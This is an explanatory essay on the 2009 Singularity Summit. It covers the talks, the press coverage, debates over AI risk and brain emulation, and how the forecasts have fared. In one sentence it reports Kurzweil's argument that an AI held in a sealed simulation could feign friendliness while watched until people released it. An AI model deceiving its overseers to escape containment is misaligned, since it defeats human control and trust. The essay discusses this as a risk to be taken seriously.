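Yudkowsky finished by asking why a country spends millions on football and so little on threats to its existence, and concluded that people are crazy. Schulman objected in The New Atlantis that people disagree about which threats matter, that politics exists to settle such disagreements, and that experts can't settle them for everyone else because the answers involve values. He also asked what was wrong with football, since people who spent everything on survival would lose sight of what they live for.

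He was right that no experiment can show how much football is worth. But Yudkowsky's question doesn't imply that people should give it up, and someone who misjudges a risk a hundredfold will spend the wrong amount on reducing it, whatever their values. One of Schulman's readers compared the spending to home insurance, which people buy without giving up everything else they enjoy.

In the panel that followed, Yudkowsky, Thiel and Aubrey de Grey discussed, among other things, how to interest such an irrational public. Wood heard them suggest trying harder, embarrassing people, and finding a popular figure to champion the cause. He saw some merit only in the third. He wrote that people copy those who seem like themselves, so early enthusiasts with strange clothes and beliefs may put everyone else off. He also mentioned soap operas that had changed behaviour in poor countries. Stories can mislead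 people about probabilities, but they are one of the better ways to get people to act.

### Seven per cent of seven billion

Salamon gave both the first and last talks. In "How Much It Matters to Know What Matters", she said that people tend to act from roles rather than goals. She gave the example of people who spend four years in medical school because they like the idea of being a doctor, without doing even basic research on salaries. The New Atlantis pointed out that a role can be a goal. Salamon advised writing down rough estimates and using them to make decisions.

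Her own example was AI. She put the risk at 7%, which Schulman took to mean a 7% chance of the world ending. She put the number of lives at about 7 billion, which gives an expected loss of 490 million lives. She then calculated a value in dollars, and concluded that people should think "damn hard" about the singularity and fund AI research and the Institute.

Thinking about a decision can be worth a large share of the money at stake. Suppose you have a million dollars to give away and two projects look equally good, but you know that one saves ten times as many lives per dollar as the other. If you choose at random, you will on average do 55% as much good as if you had chosen the better one, so it would be worth spending up to 45% of the money to find out which it is. Foresight Institute's *Yet More Thoughts on the Singularity Summit*, a post by a researcher who had worked on similar questions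 in the 1990s, praised the talk's question of how much time to spend thinking about what to think about.

Schulman found the estimates silly. They are weak because small changes in the inputs make a large difference to the result. If a catastrophe requires three things to go wrong, and each has a 40% chance given the ones before it, the total risk is 6.4%, close to Salamon's figure. At 20% each it is 0.8%, and at 60% it is about 22%. Few people could say with confidence which of these is right. *Back of the envelope calculations around the singularity*, which was inspired by one of Salamon's talks, gives a 20% chance to a fast and simple path to machine intelligence and about 60% to a slow and messy one, which would weaken her case for a sudden explosion.

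Arguing from a large risk to a donation is also difficult. With 7 billion lives at stake, lowering the risk by a thousandth of a percentage point would save 70,000 lives on average, but nobody can measure a change that small. The calculation is a good reason to learn more about the risk. To show that the Institute was the right place to donate, Salamon also needed an estimate of how much its work would reduce the risk, and Schulman's report doesn't mention one.

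### Who counts as an expert?

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, had spoken earlier that day on "How Does Society Identify Experts and When Does It Work?" Very little of what he said survives apart from the audio recording. Khan wrote only that readers should read Hanson's blog, *Overcoming Bias*.

Muehlhauser (2013) brought up the talk in an interview with Hanson, *Robin Hanson on Serious Futurism*. Hanson replied that universities and the media mostly select people for being impressive. He thought the future was a bad subject for impressing anyone, because forecasts come true too late for the forecaster to gain much from them. He may have said something different in New York in 2009.

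The panel on scientific method that Hanson joined after his talk is better documented. The moderator, James Jorasch, had used a phone app to monitor his sleep and wondered whether this was turning him into more of a robot. "That's called civilization," said Hanson. Jorasch also thought scientists wasted effort by repeating each other's work, and Hanson answered that the system works. The New Atlantis found him strangely defensive but gave none of his reasons. Another panellist, Gary Wolf, offered more of an argument, saying that competition seems to appear however people organise research, and that it even spurs new discoveries.

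### Growth that people have already borrowed against

Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, had given the Institute more than $100,000, according to Forbes (2009). In his talk, "Macroeconomics and Singularity", he asked the audience to raise their hands for the dangers that worried them. The New Atlantis estimated that 10% were worried about robots killing people, 15% about a totalitarian state using technology to oppress people, 20% about a war in the Middle East with new weapons, 30% about runaway biotechnology, and 30% about the singularity taking too long to happen. The audience laughed and applauded a lot at this last danger.

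These figures are one reporter's guesses at a show of hands, and his numbered list skips two items. If they are roughly right, Salamon had not made many people afraid of AI. But Thiel asked about Skynet, the hostile computer in the *Terminator* films, so people who feared a machine that was merely indifferent to them might not have raised their hands.

Thiel was serious about the last danger and thought it might be the greatest. He said that people had once expected Americans to become rich and bored, but that real wages had not risen since 1973 and people worked many more hours a year. A reader of Schulman's report disputed both points, and gave figures showing that average hours fell from 1,888 a year in 1973 to 1,792 in 2008. The drop in hours contradicts Thiel if he meant individual workers, but he would have a better case if he meant households, because more of them had two earners by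 2008.

The reader also said that pay had risen dramatically once you counted health insurance and other benefits, but cited only a 17% rise in employment costs over four years and didn't mention inflation. Khan remembered Thiel's claim as being about median wages, which is easier to defend. The median can stay flat while average pay rises if most of the gains go to people at the top, so a flat median is poor evidence that technology has stalled.

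Thiel used this history to explain the financial crisis of 2008, which he considered more a technology crisis than a housing or credit crisis. All credit is a claim on the future, because borrowers promise to repay it out of income they don't have yet. Most of them can do so if the economy keeps growing, but if growth is slower than expected, borrowers together owe more than they can pay.

Thiel thought whole societies had bet on future growth, so that global stability now depended on a good singularity. Suppose a country expects to grow by 3% a year for 20 years, and promises pensions and interest payments that will take 20% of its income at the end of that time. If it grows by only 1% a year, its economy will reach 1.22 times its present size instead of 1.81, about a third smaller than planned, and the same promises will take almost 30% of its income.

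Schulman compared Thiel's argument to claiming that a pair of threes should beat a flush because he had already promised his winnings to his landlord. The joke is a little unfair, since Thiel was saying that people need growth, not that they are sure to get it. But there are ways to deal with excessive promises without a superintelligence. Governments can promise less and lenders can accept losses, though both are painful.

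Schulman then asked what would happen when growth reached its limits. Thiel said there might be another collapse, which people would have to deal with then. Schulman later wondered why anyone should hurry if a collapse was coming anyway. A reader suggested that a more advanced society could deflect a meteor or stop a pandemic, and Schulman replied that this was a different argument from Thiel's. It is also a better one, because it gives people a reason to want progress sooner even if growth eventually stops.

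In other brief answers, Thiel predicted no more bubbles for 20 years, only a continuous boom or a continuous bust, because people had become too aware of the pattern. He said the government paid far too little attention to science and technology, but also that it had no role in innovation. Asked about Francis Fukuyama's fear that enhanced people would form a separate class, he said that technology filters down, as mobile phones had. The New Atlantis recorded no questions about the conflict between Thiel's views and Salamon's opening talk. If people have only one chance to design a safe superintelligence, hurrying to build it could be more dangerous than waiting.

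## What did reporters make of the Summit, and how have its forecasts held up?

Most of the reporters who went to the Summit enjoyed it but doubted its predictions. Stuart Fox, who blogged from the hall for Popular Science, thought that Kurzweil was on to something but that nobody knew what it was or when it would arrive. (An abridged copy of his post on Kurzweil survives in Ross's collection.) The other writers had similar doubts but differed in how much they sympathised with the speakers.

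### The writers and their sympathies

David Orban wrote the warmest review, in Singularity Hub, where he called the weekend a resounding success. He was close to the organisers. Before the event, he wrote in *Singularity Summit 09 coming up in New York* (Orban, 2009) that Vassar had invited him to make videos with the speakers.

Ronald Bailey was sympathetic too. He had covered the 2007 Summit for the libertarian magazine Reason and written a book in favour of biotechnology. His report mostly sets out the speakers' arguments, including Kurzweil's objection to Chalmers's sealed simulation. According to Reason, Kurzweil said the AI would notice people watching it and could pretend to be friendly until they let it out.

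Courtney Boyd Myers, writing for Forbes's business readers, asked where money could be made in AI. She got a sceptical view from Ariel Rabkin, a computer science doctoral student at Berkeley who had not attended the Summit. Rabkin told her that nobody was close to human-comparable AI and that none of his colleagues had ever mentioned the singularity.

Glenn Derene of Popular Mechanics also thought the speakers underestimated the difficulty. He argued that people must work out what human intelligence is before they can decide what they want from artificial intelligence. He planned to unplug any computer that started improving itself and hit it with a baseball bat.

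Razib Khan, who wrote the Gene Expression blog at Discover, already knew Salamon and said he went mostly to socialise. Ari Schulman, the harshest of the regular reporters, wrote for a New Atlantis blog critical of transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome limits such as ageing. He had also published an essay arguing that minds are not like computers. He still called Chalmers's talk far and away the best of the first day, which is stronger evidence of its quality than the same praise from a supporter would be. Wood also thought it was the day's best talk. Khan preferred Schmidhuber, whom Schulman found lively but mostly wrong.

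The reports differ even on simple facts. Fox described a standing ovation for Kurzweil, while The New Atlantis said a few people tried to start one and failed. The two reports may describe different talks, since Kurzweil spoke on both days.

Schulman complained mainly that the first day's talks were too short for their technical detail, and that many speakers had added a few remarks about the singularity to the beginning and end of an old talk. He skipped the first talks on Sunday because they looked peripheral. Khan partly agreed. He couldn't follow the technical parts of Arel's talk, but he thought Nielsen's talk on quantum computing was one of the best he had seen for a mixed audience. Schulman liked it too. How well speakers explained their subjects in 20 or 30 minutes therefore mattered more than how difficult the subjects were.

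In his closing retrospective, which *Singularity Summit Postscript* quotes at length, Schulman said that many people wanted more time to question the speakers. Khan noticed that the coffee room was always full.

### "The Rapture for nerds"

Several writers compared the singularity to religion. Derene called it a techno-futurist rapture, and Fox called Kurzweil its first prophet. When a reader told Schulman that the speakers sounded like Christians awaiting the Rapture, he quoted the novelist Ken MacLeod's phrase "the Rapture for nerds". But he added that transhumanists want to bring about their Rapture themselves, without God.

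The blogger Al Fin meant the comparison to religion partly as praise. In *Singularity Summit Postscript* (2009), he wrote that religions have promised immortal bodies and unlimited minds for thousands of years, and that faith combined with scientific rigour could achieve amazing things.

The comparison fits some of what happened. Schulman heard people asking each other where "Ray" was, and thought Kurzweil's talks mainly reassured the crowd that the coach was still in control. But the resemblance isn't evidence against the forecasts, because people can hope for things that are likely to happen. The audience also doubted some of what it heard. When Arel said AGI could arrive in about ten years and asked for a show of hands, Khan saw most people disagree.

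The science journalist Carl Zimmer came as a sceptic and did more than the other reporters to check what he heard. For *Can You Live Forever?* (Zimmer, 2010), he looked up Kurzweil's old predictions. In 1990, Kurzweil predicted that a computer would be world chess champion by 1998, and IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. In 1999, he predicted that bioengineered treatments would greatly reduce deaths from cancer and heart disease by 2009, but they did not.

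Zimmer argued that understanding grows more slowly than technology. By October 2009, scientists had sequenced the complete genomes of 4,087 flu viruses, but New Yorkers facing swine flu could still only wash their hands and wait for a vaccine. Fox made a similar argument about the human genome and expected the brain to turn out just as complicated.

### How to copy a brain

Anders Sandberg's roadmap for whole brain emulation depends on technology and understanding advancing together. He first had to decide how much detail a copy of a brain needs. Physicists can predict the pressure of a gas without following every molecule, because the molecules' motions average out. If the brain can also be described at a higher level without tracking every molecule, an emulation can ignore most of its chemistry. Sandberg was optimistic about this, but Bishop's notes in Jata's thread show that Sandberg considered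 it an open scientific question.

The work then has three stages:

1. **Scanning.** A human brain has a volume of about 1.4 litres. At the resolution Sandberg wanted, 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres, it contains about a billion trillion separate points, which would fill roughly a billion one-terabyte drives at one byte each. His favourite scanner, at Texas A&M, shaved brain tissue with a knife and photographed it as it went, but Zimmer put its resolution at only 160 nanometres. Electron microscopes could see finer detail, but only in tiny samples.
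2. **Interpretation.** Software has to trace every neuron's branches through a dense tangle and work out which connections excite the next neuron and which inhibit it. In 2009, people did much of this by hand. Sandberg joked that graduate students were cheap and that an intelligence explosion would make them even cheaper.
3. **Simulation.** A computer divides each neuron into compartments, calculates the electrical activity in each, and passes signals to other neurons across the connections, called synapses. The record simulation that Sandberg cited had 11 billion synapses.

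Bailey reported that Sandberg thought human brain emulation was only 20 years away, which would mean 2029. Zimmer, who heard the same talk, wrote "a few decades". Sandberg thought an emulation would probably have a mind, but he said he had no evidence for this and wanted to test it, though he wouldn't be the first volunteer.

Fox probably misunderstood Sandberg as saying that the first AI *must* be a copy of somebody's brain, and worried that every later AI would inherit the personality of a hard-up student who volunteered for the experiment. Bailey quotes Sandberg as saying that uploaded humans would come if AI did not "get here first", which allows for AI that isn't copied from a brain.

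Randal Koene then argued that people should want emulation. He said that treating ageing one ailment at a time was like whack-a-mole, while a copied mind could have backups in several places. He added that scientists could test treatments on emulated brains before trying them on patients. A questioner asked why emulated people shouldn't have the same right as anyone else not to be experimented on. Koene saw no reason why they shouldn't, and the audience applauded.

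The New Atlantis pointed out that this undermined Koene's case for experimenting on emulations. He answered in part that scientists could undo any damage by restoring a backup. That would address lasting injury, but not pain during the experiment or the question of consent. Jata's notes mention informed consent, but requiring it would remove much of the convenience of using emulations.

After the Summit, Zimmer asked Olaf Sporns, a neuroscientist at Indiana University, about copying an individual's mind. Sporns, who had helped build a model of the connections between 1,000 brain regions, said, "This is not going to happen." He did expect brain simulations to reveal general laws of thinking networks, which engineers could use to build robots with humanlike cognition.

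### Would emulation be safer?

A workshop at the Summit compared the two routes to AGI. Salamon reports in *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?* that in an informal poll, the vast majority of participants thought emulation would be the safer route. They disagreed about which would come first.

Salamon gives three reasons why emulation might be safer. People know a lot about human psychology, so they could choose whom to copy and design institutions that gave the copies good incentives. This partly answers Fox's worry about the student. Emulations could run fast and in large numbers, which would help them supervise later and less humanlike AIs. Emulations could also do more thinking for each unit of computing power, so they might design those AIs from a deep theory instead of by brute force.

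The second reason could work against safety, because a large number of fast emulations could also build dangerous AI sooner. Cannell (2009), a reply in *Singularity Summit 09* to Sandberg's account of the Summit, also suggested that AGI researchers could borrow from brain simulations long before anyone had a complete emulation. Work on the safer route might then speed up the other one. Gary Marcus told Zimmer he had the same worry, that people might learn enough from the brain to build a machine that could increase its own intelligence.

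Cannell thought AGI was probably easier and could come first, because scanning technology was so far behind. He also thought a new AGI would need a virtual or robotic body and have to learn slowly, as a child does. He was right about scanning, but today's leading AI systems learned mostly from text and other recorded data rather than as a child does.

### What is settled

Arel's forecast is the easiest to judge. He said AGI was "possible" within ten years, which is hard to disprove, but in his interview with Orban he also described a ten-year roadmap that would cost millions of dollars, not billions. No AGI arrived by 2019, and companies have since spent many billions on AI without claiming to have reached it. Marcus was right when he told Zimmer, after one of the talks, that he didn't believe anyone would figure it out in ten years.

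Arel did choose a promising direction. Jata's notes list a paper by Arel on "deep learning", in which layers of a network learn increasingly complex patterns. The leading AI systems now broadly work this way.

Brain emulation has advanced a great deal since 2009 but is still far from a human brain. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, reviewed the field for five species:

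| Animal | Map of the brain's wiring | Recording and simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | Complete, about ten times over | About half of the neurons recorded at once; models reproduce some behaviours |
| Fruit fly | Complete | Whole-brain models predict responses in feeding and grooming |
| Larval zebrafish | Scanned; people are still correcting the map | About 80% of the brain recorded at once |
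| Mouse | One cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the brain | About 1% of neurons recorded at once |
| Human | One cubic millimetre, with 104 neurons fully checked | Very small areas recorded; greatly simplified simulations approach full scale |

Sandberg's second stage has improved the most. AI now does much of the tracing, and the cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the original roundworm map to about $100 for recent zebrafish work. At $100 each, mapping a human brain's 86 billion neurons would cost $8.6 trillion. Mapping a mouse brain would cost about $7 billion, and probably more, since mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace.

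A bigger difficulty is that a map shows which neurons are connected but not exactly how each one behaves. Many settings of a simulation fit the same map, so researchers also need recordings from a living brain, preferably the one that was mapped. Zanichelli and colleagues call such paired data exceptionally rare. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone mapping the complete male fruit fly brain* describes a preliminary paired dataset for one larval zebrafish.

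Nobody yet knows which biological details an emulation can leave out, so Sandberg's comparison with a gas is still unproven. Fox and Zimmer were right that a complete list of the brain's parts would not by itself explain how it works.

In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems announced an emulated fruit fly brain in a simulated body. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the company had published the code for the brain, which was based on a 2024 model, but not the new part that connected it to the body. Eon planned to emulate a mouse within two years. That seems very optimistic given how little of a mouse brain anyone has mapped, and a human emulation by 2029 seems even more so.

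### What is still a forecast

Kurzweil's forecast, also for 2029, has held up better, but reporters gave two versions of it. Fox wrote that a single computer would match the human brain's storage and speed by then. Myers wrote that machines would surpass human intelligence, a much stronger claim.

The first version depends on what counts as a single computer. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse brain takes about 0.1 petaflops (100 trillion calculations a second) and one to two terabytes of memory. One of the best current chips is fast enough, but has less than a third of a terabyte of memory. If each human neuron needs as much computation and memory as a mouse neuron, a human brain takes roughly 100 petaflops and 1,000 to 2,000 terabytes. The largest supercomputers can already manage that, but a single chip falls far short. Jata's notes give Sandberg's figure for a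 realistic human simulation as 100 teraflops, which is the same as Zanichelli and colleagues' 2025 estimate for a mouse, so either the estimates for a human brain have risen a thousandfold or Jata misheard.

The second version no longer sounds extreme. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that DeepMind's founder expects AGI in two to three years.

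Forecasts like this can change quickly. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a member of the forecasting group, moved his median date for an easier milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. The milestone is AI so good at programming that a company would sooner lay off all its software engineers than stop using it. The group's next update made only small changes. Forecasts that can shift by a year or more within a few months are evidence of what well-informed people expect, but not a precise guide to the date.

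Recent experience gives some reason to take the early dates seriously. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that most people, including AI researchers, had expected too little. The main exception was company leaders, who tended to expect in six months what took six to 18. If Hassabis is wrong by the same proportion, his two to three years could become as many as nine.

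It may also be hard to agree on when AGI has arrived. Derene wanted a definition of intelligence before anyone built an artificial version. Engineers made great progress without one, but standards for AGI differ. Hassabis means a system with human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, while Myers's version of Kurzweil's forecast requires machines to surpass human intelligence, so a machine could meet Hassabis's standard years before it met the one Myers describes.
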